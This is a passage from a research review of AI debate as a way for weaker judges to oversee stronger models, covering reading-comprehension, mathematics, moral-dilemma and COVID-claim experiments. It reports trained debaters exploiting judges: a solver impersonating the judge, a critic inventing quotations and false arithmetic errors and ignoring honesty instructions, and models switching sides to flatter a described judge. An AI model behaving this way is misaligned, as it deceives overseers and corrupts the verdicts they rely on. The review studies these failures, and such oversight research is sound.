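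Arnesen and colleagues give three reasons why consultancy does worse than debate. The judge hears evidence for only one answer, can't compare the two cases directly, and is easier to exploit when the consultant trains without an opponent. They tested the first two by changing how the judge read the consultants' speeches. With a single consultancy, the judge's accuracy was 68%, averaged over the stages of training. Averaging the judge's scores from two consultancies, one for each answer, raised this to 72%, and showing the judge both sets of speeches together raised it to 75%. Debate reached 77%. The remaining gap of two percentage points may reflect the absence of an opponent during the consultants' training, though the evidence for that comes mostly from how the speeches changed.

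The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as its starting version. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models on GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Across the stages of training, debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned the quirks of one judge, while the debaters learned something that worked on both. This is reassuring when the story question has a known answer, because the debaters' speeches also made the judge more accurate. Without an answer key, a high correlation could equally come from a trick that works on many judges.

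Rebuttal added little, as the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. Most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge evidence for both answers, and there was little sign of debaters exposing each other's misleading claims. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that an opponent will expose manipulation than the headline result suggests.

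### What the reading task made possible

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by giving a model judge only the quotations, only the debaters' arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues expect that, without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would be unable to detect this.

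Debate's benefit also depended on the judge not having read the story. Khan and colleagues found no benefit when a weaker judge and stronger debaters had the same information, for example on general-knowledge questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the methods on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge, and even then the weakest judge gained nothing. On the other tasks, the gain was small or absent, and judge accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. Selecting the best of four sampled arguments, a stand-in for training, appeared to make debaters more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate. The researchers considered this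 a mildly bad sign for debate training.

Debate can improve judgments even without a hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* reports that people became more accurate after such debates, though weaker model judges mostly did not. For programming and logic problems, Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help a model judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of relying on the critic's word. In the pairings where debate failed, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken.

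In the reading task, one side is correct, and the debater arguing for it usually has better passages to choose from. Selecting for persuasive arguments therefore also tends to select for informative ones. Training can then favour the truth even if the judge is gullible, provided the judge's gullibility doesn't outweigh the difference in evidence.

### Which of these features survive on contested questions

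Disputed facts, such as the causes of climate change, share most of these features, and software can check quotations from published research. But no single text contains all the relevant evidence. A debater who denies the warming can quote a genuine report of an unusually cold winter, and the opponent may need several studies to put it in context. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their results would apply to such a large body of evidence. Judges also have prior opinions about the climate, whereas in Khan and colleagues' debates about fiction, mistaken intuitions or prior beliefs contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts. Still, the contrast between debate and consultancy seems to hold for disputed facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), confidently wrong consultants sharply reduced a GPT-4o judge's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 and the climate,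 while debate was more robust.

Debates about open empirical questions share fewer features with reading-comprehension debates. In a debate about how the car ban would affect shops, the debaters can quote takings from other cities, and software can check the figures. But today's evidence may favour a forecast that turns out to be wrong, in which case an honest debater defending the right one should lose. Over many questions, the correct side might still have an advantage if the available evidence is a reasonable guide to the outcome. But a developer could not check for years whether training had widened that advantage, and might rely on the debaters' ratings in the meantime.

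Only the quotations carry over to questions of value, and they are less useful there. A debater can accurately quote residents on what quiet streets mean to them, but that doesn't settle how much quiet should count. There is also no correct side whose lead anyone could calculate, so the developer has only the overall rating.

One side may still have an advantage, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argued more convincingly for positions they already held. Optimisation might widen that advantage, as it widened the correct side's lead in the reading task. Verdicts would then drift towards the model's own opinions, and the developer would see ratings rise just as they did when verdicts about the stories became more accurate.

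## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics

Debaters trained on mathematics can learn from the judge's verdicts alone, as they would on a contested question. Researchers can use the correct answers to measure how much the debaters have learned to exploit the judge. Unlike the judges in the 2024 experiments with short stories, a judge of mathematics also sees the whole problem and can check each step, so rhetoric should be less useful than in a debate about a car ban.

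### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary-school students, and kept half for testing. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the test problems by itself. The debating model starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge. The judge reads only the players' final text, not their private reasoning. Each player's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes.

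For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob. The judge read only Alice's solution and its votes supplied the reward, much as in consultancy, except that Alice chose which answer to defend. In another run, a program compared Alice's final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. That run shows roughly how good the model can become when it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

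To detect exploitation, Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the solutions:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP (true positives) is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. FP (false positives) is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN (false negatives) is the number of correct solutions it rejects. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. In the invented example below, Alice submits 100 solutions, 75 of them correct, and the judge votes once on each.

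| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Alice exploits the judge | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.97 | 76% | 0.17 |
| Bob exploits the judge | 30 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.34 |

When Alice exploits the judge, the reward climbs almost to its maximum although the solutions have not improved. The judge's accuracy falls by only 9 points, because a judge who accepts nearly everything is usually right when most solutions are correct. The MCC shows the damage more clearly, and it also falls when Bob persuades the judge to reject correct solutions.

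### What changed when the solver had an opponent

Without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily as Alice's reward rose. Alice learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in commentary inserted into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Alice also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

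With Bob, the MCC held steady for much longer. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but late in training it didn't show the tricks from the run without an opponent. Accuracy on the test problems levelled off instead of falling. At its peak, it was 72.6% for Alice alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. With one more decimal place, the share of the gap that debate closed was

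(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

A ratio of two small differences is sensitive to small changes in either one. If debate had peaked one point lower, the ratio would have been 24%. The figures combine three runs without Bob and four with Bob, but there was only one run on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty of debate's lead. They give more weight to accuracy staying near its peak.

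Some of that stability might come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training could delay exploitation even without an opponent, but it explains the higher peak in accuracy less well. Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, Alice learned to exploit it even faster than in the ordinary run without Bob. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined rapidly.

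In a side experiment relevant to the argument that training selects for manipulation, Kenton and colleagues repeated the runs without Bob on a fifth of the training data. The model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, while the model trained on verdicts lost much less of its reward. They conclude that convincing and exploiting a judge generalises more easily than solving problems correctly, perhaps because the judge makes the same errors on many problems while mathematical skills are more specific. A frightening story that works on many topics could spread for the same reason.

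### What the critic learned

Early in training Bob often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to attack solutions mainly by pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing, and by complaining about ambiguities in the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. The complaints about wording sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

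Pointing out a skipped step is fair criticism, but it can mislead the judge, who was told to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A solution with a gap in its reasoning can still reach the right answer, so Bob could get a correct answer rejected by pointing to a real but harmless gap. Such selective evidence can work even when the question has a definite answer.

Bob's default instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and directed it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the outcome. But the reward favored objecting even when Alice was right. If Bob confirmed a correct solution, Alice would probably receive all eight votes and Bob none. A doubtful objection that won a single vote would earn Bob a reward of 0.125. In other runs, Bob was instructed to present the strongest evidence against Alice. It ended up behaving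 in the same adversarial, nitpicking way under both sets of instructions.

The reward could also override an instruction to deceive. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. During training, Alice came to ignore this instruction and solve the problems, because it had more to gain from correct solutions than from obeying. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of the ordinary runs. Bob, when instructed to lead a weakened judge to the wrong verdict, kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist. Training did not correct this habit, because the judge kept believing the false objections and Bob could win with them.

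An honesty prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a debater will behave after training. A developer could tell both sides in the car ban debate to cite unfavourable as well as favourable evidence. But if a speech about three successful cities wins more votes than one about all eight, training will gradually weaken the effect of that instruction too.

The weakened judge in these runs couldn't reason in private and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, even a Bob given ordinary instructions relied mostly on bluffing. It routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, although it could consult Alice's solution. Unlike in the reading experiments, no software marked which quotations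 were genuine.

Giving Alice a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable, bringing accuracy under the weakened judge close to that of ordinary debate under the standard judge. But Alice used bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob in the rebuttal. Verdicts can evidently improve while the debaters' conduct gets worse, so a developer who sees better verdicts still has to read the speeches to check how the debaters behaved.

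Bob also tried to pressure the standard judge. In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues describe "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge", including demands that it reject Alice's solution because of some catastrophic flaw. They call this judge exploitation by Bob and count it among the main drawbacks of their method.

To test whether Bob could have learned to persuade honestly, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and used the correct answers to reward Bob. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending Alice or attacking it. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently to give a useful signal, and the two rewards aren't directly comparable. Still, Bob could recognise good solutions and had trouble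 learning to convey that to the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots is considerably easier to learn.

### Word limits and untrained critics

In preliminary runs without a length limit on critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer attacks, the judge rewarded their length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward in proportion to the excess. These limits did not apply to Alice's solution or anyone's private reasoning. The limits kept training stable, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

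The limits may prevent a critic from convincing the judge of a real but subtle error, which can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues accept this drawback because, with current models and protocols, they expect unrestricted players to exploit the judge. Part of the problem is the order of play, since Bob sees Alice's solution before choosing an attack, while Alice has to write a solution that can withstand any attack.

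The right word limit would be harder to set for a contested question. In mathematics, the researchers could see that 150 words was short enough because the MCC held up. If two opposed debaters both became long-winded, each would still win half the time, so the researchers couldn't detect the problem from win rates. A word limit also doesn't select for honesty. A tight limit could make the emotional speech relatively stronger, because the story about the girl on the bicycle fits into fifty words, but an explanation of why the air measurements from two cities aren't comparable may not.

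Another way to avoid training a critic in rhetoric is to leave it untrained, but the evidence on whether this would work is mixed. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic, Bob, had to learn alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 coding, logic and formal-proof questions, its researchers generated a pool of solutions and critiques, scored them with a weak judge, and calculated what would happen if each side could choose the best of several attempts.

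On the coding questions, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best lowered their accuracy. An ordinary critique of each solution removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques instead added almost nothing. If that result also held for training, a developer could keep the opponent without rewarding it for winning. But Arcadia Alignment considers the question open. Its method makes a separate selection for each problem, so it can't show what happens when a model learns one trick and applies it everywhere, as Kenton and colleagues' smaller-data runs suggested.

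### Better solutions and worse verdicts

A smaller project, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, trained debaters on easier competition problems. It used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge. The solver became more accurate during training and, with this judge, did better than a solver trained without a critic. But the judge became less accurate. In the longer version of the debate, its agreement with the correct answers dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

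The critic had learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, it first said that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the closing turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These attacks also persuaded a stronger judge, but more slowly. The researchers blamed the rules of the game, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. They suggested penalising critiques that the solver can show to be baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

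Solutions improved even while the judge was rejecting good ones, because training reinforces whatever scores above the average for the problem. The judge only has to accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic has become so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still score four times as high on average, so the solver keeps learning to produce them.

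This result came from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and they think this led the project to limit the length of the model's reasoning artificially. The project's limit of 768 tokens, or several hundred words, also let the critic write much more than Bob could. In both experiments, though, training with an opponent made the solver more accurate than training against the weak judge alone, and the critic learned to use emphasis in place of substance.

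On a contested question, improvement in the solver's answers might hide the critic's growing skill at exploiting the judge. A developer could have specialists read a sample of opening answers, find them improved, and assume that the judge was working well. But the critic would be exploiting the judge in the attacks that followed, and the model's weights would retain what it had learned about making them.

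### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues did not train their critic, so their results show what an opponent can contribute before the reward changes its behaviour. The critic could also agree with the solver. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, though one gain shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings.

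For debate to help, the critic must classify solutions better than the judge, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither condition was met in these pairings. In one of them, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, compared with 31% when a critic was present.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and found that debate did better than consultancy in five of eight pairings. Their results are less favourable to debate when it is compared with a judge who saw only the solution. In mathematics, the strongest pairing's score rose from 0.641 to 0.690 with debate, another's hardly changed (from 0.750 to 0.746), and the weakest pairing's fell from 0.625 to 0.575. Some of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy therefore exists because consultancy made judges worse, as its one-sided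 speeches led them to agree with wrong solutions.

Judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the strongest Qwen pairing, one of the successes, the judge's recall (usually the share of correct solutions it accepts) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The problems that fooled the critic were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check for themselves. Deferring to the critic helps a judge as long as the critic is honest and well informed. If training then rewards the critic for rejections, the critic can learn to exploit that deference.

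Mathematics was also an awkward test of whether judges can follow an argument. Elasky and colleagues report in an earlier version of the post that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical intermediate steps, even on recent olympiad problems they were unlikely to have memorised. A critic who refutes such a step shows that the reasoning is bad, but not that the answer is wrong. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small sample with known answers before using debate on a new kind of question, but no such sample exists for value questions.

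The condition that a critic be "better at classifying answers" has no obvious meaning in a debate over whether quiet streets matter more than convenience. An experimenter could apply it only to the factual parts of the debate, by testing whether the critic is better than the judge at telling if a pollution figure is right or if shops recovered in another city. But a critic that passes this test could still be no better than the judge at weighing quiet against convenience.

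The judge's own considered opinion could also serve as the standard. Before any debate, some judges could spend several days with the evidence and the arguments on both sides and then record a verdict. The critic would have a useful advantage if it predicted these verdicts better than the judges' first impressions did. This makes the condition testable, but it doesn't make the critic safe. A model that can predict what people will value after reflection can probably also predict what will sway them before it, and a reward based on verdicts doesn't distinguish between using one ability and using the other.

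The judge's side of the condition transfers only partly from mathematics to contested questions. A judge can check quotations, figures and the consistency of an argument, but it can only use its own values to judge how much a quiet street is worth. If it deferred to the critic on that, it would be adopting the critic's values.

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge model that is not used in training. Such a judge could catch invented quotations and would probably not be swayed by capital letters. It would help less against a misleading framing that appeals to both it and the training judge, and its verdict on questions of value would still be an opinion.

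### Two ways to read the results

The results are encouraging if we look at Alice, the solver. When the solver was trained against a judge alone, it learned to impersonate the judge, and adding an opponent largely prevented such tricks. The researchers intend to deploy only Alice's first answer, not the rest of the exchange. These runs are the best evidence so far that debate can produce better answers even when the judge is imperfect.

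Bob's behavior supports a more discouraging reading. The judge could in principle check everything Bob said, and Bob was instructed to be honest, yet it still learned to bluff and to argue by emphasis. Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to find it substantially harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones in subjective domains, which would give a debater more to gain from using them. On the other hand, Bob's weaker objections often failed to persuade the standard judge, and no people judged these debates. Capital letters and accusations may work on language models but would irritate a human reader.

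Both readings are right about the role they describe, so which one applies to a debater on a contested question depends on the role it plays. If developers assign one model to defend the car ban and another to oppose it, both are in something like Bob's position, because each has to try to win the verdict and can't concede. If they let a model choose its own answer and have a critic attack it, the model is in Alice's position. But Alice learned mathematics because correct solutions tended to survive Bob's attacks better than wrong ones, and the model would lack that signal. A view about what streets are for might survive because it's well argued, but also because it's too vague to attack or because the judge already held it.

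## Debates on moral dilemmas and disputed facts before judges with prior views

A debater has an advantage when the judge already favours its side, and a debater who knows the judge's views can try to gain that advantage. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 used debates about moral dilemmas, disputed facts and unfamiliar science, with judges who had prior views. Because the experiments did not train the debaters, they show which habits models would bring to debate training, but not which of those habits training would strengthen.

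### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Carro and colleagues collected 250 short scenarios, mostly moral dilemmas, and 50 opinion questions. In one scenario, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on an invention after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and each model's most frequent answer counted as its view.

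The researchers kept the 145 questions on which rewording changed no model's view. This filter makes the measured views more credible, but it also favours questions where one side is much stronger. For example, one of the remaining scenarios asks whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have, and few informed people would disagree about the answer.

Before a debate, the researchers told a model that its goal was to convince the judge, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description to clash with the model's own view. For example, when a model put doing one's duty above retribution, they described a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models frequently chose to defend the view the judge would probably share instead of their own. They rarely abandoned their own view without a description of the judge,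 and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Expecting an opponent did not reliably prevent switching, since the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates than in consultancies, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite.

The models were following instructions, since the prompt made persuasion the goal and then gave them a reason to switch. A lawyer might do the same. The result doesn't show that they would abandon their views in a conversation where nobody had asked them to win. The tailoring came before any debate training, but the models had already been trained on human ratings, which can reward agreement with the rater and so might have encouraged it.

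Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, decided the debates in place of the judge described to the debaters. It was instructed to stay analytical and objective and had no personality to imitate, so arguments written for a vindictive vigilante were read by a neutral model. The experiment therefore shows that models tailor their position, but not that doing so wins debates. Carro and colleagues leave open how the choice of side affects a model's win rate.

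In debate training, the views that matter are those of the judge that supplies the reward. The debater wouldn't need a description of this judge, because it could learn what the judge tends to favour from thousands of verdicts. Suppose a judge sides with the car ban in 80% of debates, whoever argues for it, and a debater can choose its side. Supporting the ban then wins 60 percentage points more often than opposing it. By the formula used earlier for styles of argument, with β = 0.1, this lead would multiply the odds of supporting the ban by *e*⁶, or about 400, compared with only 2.7 for a style with a 10-point lead.

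A debater that can choose its side would have far more to gain from learning the judge's opinion than from learning to tell a story in a frightening way. If both debaters chose freely and learned to give the judge's answer, nobody would defend the other side. Developers can prevent this by assigning sides, but debaters could still tailor their wording to the judge.

### What decided the verdicts on moral questions

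Haiku judged each question many times, with different models defending each side. Carro and colleagues measured how often it chose the same answer. The lowest possible score is 50%, when the verdicts split evenly. A judge that tossed a coin would score higher on average, because its verdicts would seldom split exactly in half. The last column gives the calculated average for such a judge.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Haiku's agreement with itself | Expected from coin tosses |
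|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate in turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate with simultaneous speeches | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

When two models exchanged sides, Haiku mostly stayed with the same answer instead of following the stronger model, so the debaters' skill did not decide everything. Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role. Another possibility is that one side had the better case, as with the trainer's invented qualifications. They could have separated the two explanations by asking Haiku for its own answer before it read any speeches, and they recommend measuring judges' prior beliefs in future work. Haiku also read each simultaneous debate twice, with the speeches in a different order, so the total count of verdicts overstates how many were independent.

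The models' debating skill still affected the verdicts. In simultaneous debates, after the researchers balanced the sides, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time, GPT-4o 69% and Claude Sonnet 4 61%. If Haiku, the judge, had ignored the speeches and always voted for the answer it preferred, every model would have won half of its debates.

All four debaters also had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view, and consultants won more often when they argued for theirs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But Haiku may have favoured those arguments because it shared the debaters' views. The four debaters seem to have mostly agreed with one another, since the researchers could sort the questions by the moral norm that the models put first, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise. If so, the "sincere"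 side was usually the same for every debater, and a judge who already favoured that side would produce the same pattern. Questions on which the debaters disagree would be a better test, because each side would be sincere for one model and insincere for another.

The quality ratings fit this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that a model had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against it. It tended to rate the insincere argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported. It picked the sincere argument as the less aggressive of the pair about 54% of the time. Carro and colleagues note that lying takes people more effort and can make their stories more elaborate, but doubt that this applies to AI systems. A simpler explanation is that a less obvious position needs more argument than an obvious one, such as that a trainer shouldn't invent qualifications.

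The speeches with better ratings tended to be on the losing side. If a developer had tried to discourage manipulation by rewarding the quality of arguments instead of the verdict, the reward would have favoured models arguing against their own views on these questions.

### Speaking order

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer the first within the same round, and nobody can answer its final speech. Carro and colleagues ran 290 such debates for each of the six pairings of models. If speaking second gave no advantage, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win 162 or more only about one time in 40. It won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

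Some of this advantage may come from the choice of sides. The first speaker chose its side after reading about the judge, and the second had to take the other. Since first speakers often switched to the side that the described judge would favour, second speakers often got the side that the models themselves believed in. If Haiku believed in that side too, it had a reason to vote for the second speaker regardless of order. The researchers had each model open some of the debates, which balances the models' skill, but assigning sides at random would also remove the link between speaking order and side.

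Other evidence suggests that speaking order matters by itself. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues found that a GPT-4o judge's accuracy on questions with known answers depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first. Critics trained on mathematics also learned to save their attacks for the last turn. Simultaneous speeches remove the advantage within a round, but each side must then wait until the next round to reply.

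### People with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

Disputed facts, unlike moral dilemmas, can be checked against an answer key, so researchers can tell whether debate corrects a judge or only reinforces a prior view. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They used 121 specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Judges said whether a claim was true, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again.

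The researchers collected factual sources supporting the correct answers and misinformation supporting the wrong ones, so debaters on both sides could cite web pages that backed their position. The judges saw only the material that the debaters chose to cite.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
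| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over consultancy was largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered those judges' accuracy. Among sceptics, the two methods did not differ significantly. The evidence that debate helps one group more than the other is weak, since the test for that difference was not significant.

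Consultants could move judges in either direction. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 74.7% of sessions in which the consultant defended it. Mainstream judges who started out right kept their answer in only 39.5% of sessions in which the consultant defended the wrong one. Judges changed their answers in about a quarter of debates, where an opponent argued the other side, but in more than a third of consultancies. Haiku's verdicts on moral questions were also more stable in debates than in consultancies. An opponent therefore protects judges who start out right, but may also make it easier for judges who start out wrong to stay wrong.

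The way judges were chosen weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice. Their initial answers were only slightly better, which suggests they did not know much more about COVID-19, but careful people may also learn more from an exchange. This problem affects the seven-point gain within debates less, but that gain also lacks a control group of judges who simply thought again or read the sources without hearing from a debater.

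The judges' general outlook also had little effect on their first answers, as sceptics started only about two points below the mainstream group. Someone who believes in masks, for example, may be quick to reject the true claim that cloth ones work less well. So the experiment shows that debate can help people with opposing outlooks assess specific claims, which is easier than overcoming a firm belief about the claim itself. Debate corrected 61.5% of judges who began with a wrong answer and less than 40% confidence in it, but 33.3% of those who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence.

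Debate made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

### How the two sides argued

Rahman and colleagues had two models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts and counted a strategy only when both models detected it. They published separate figures for truthful and untruthful consultants but combined the debaters. These are the shares of claims for which each strategy appeared before mainstream judges:

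| Strategy | Consultants defending the wrong answer | Consultants defending the right answer | Debaters on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | 48% | 56% | 67% |
| Alternative explanations | 35% | 25% | 27% |
| Critical thinking | 23% | 15% | 28% |
| Harm | 10% | 5% | 3% |

Untruthful consultants relied somewhat less on evidence than truthful ones, and somewhat more on alternative explanations, appeals to critical thinking and talk of harm. The pattern was similar with sceptical judges, except that both kinds of consultant offered alternative explanations about equally often. Stories, empathy and attempts to build rapport were rare throughout. The consultants were allowed to use them, since their instructions mentioned "emotional resonance where appropriate" and put winning ahead of absolute honesty.

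Training would start with little emotional storytelling on questions like these, which is mildly reassuring. But the labels had no category for selective evidence, which was built into the task by giving each side sources that supported its position. An auditor who counted only emotional appeals would miss a consultant who defended a false claim in calm, well-referenced prose.

### Arguments written for a particular judge

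Rahman and colleagues also tested tailored wording, this time with assigned sides. They gave GPT-4o judges the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. In some debates, the debaters also saw the judge's profile. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they did not. Tailoring did not appear to make the judges less accurate, perhaps because both sides could do it.

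However, GPT-4o judges given a person's beliefs and background are poor substitutes for that person. Without this profile, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, close to the human judges' 70.1%. Adding the profile made it more accurate than the human judges but did not make it vote more like them. After debates, judges with a profile agreed with the corresponding person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for judges without one. The profiles therefore did not reproduce the bias that the experiment needed. The researchers suggest repeating the test with human judges whose beliefs the debaters know.

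The climate part of the study used only model judges. Of the 184 climate claims, 146 were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have been right about 79% of the time. This makes raw accuracy hard to interpret.

### Judges with weaker views

Much the same team as in the moral-dilemma experiment later studied topics on which people have less settled opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image biological molecules. About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic. A participant who wrongly believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed might have to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded early research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued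 both sides in three turns of about 100 words, without knowing what the judge believed.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028), while in consultancies it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study divided its 507 participants among five conditions, and the debate percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 right before the debates and 53 after.

The debate group also happened to start well below 50% accuracy on questions with only two possible answers, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only confused people into guessing. After the exchange, the group was about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, but with 80 or 90 people in each, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Another group, which read the debates before discussing them together, provides better evidence that debate helped. Its accuracy rose from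 52.0% to 63.0% after reading and before any discussion, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helped, but by less than the 16-point headline gain implies.

Model judges had mixed results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, whose title is more negative than its data. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

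The researchers also gave judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after debates if the belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate if it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). It seems to have taken from the debate whatever supported its assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Some of these results may reflect obedience to the instructions, which asked judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. In debate training, where the judge is usually a model, the same speeches could therefore correct one judge's mistake and reinforce another's.

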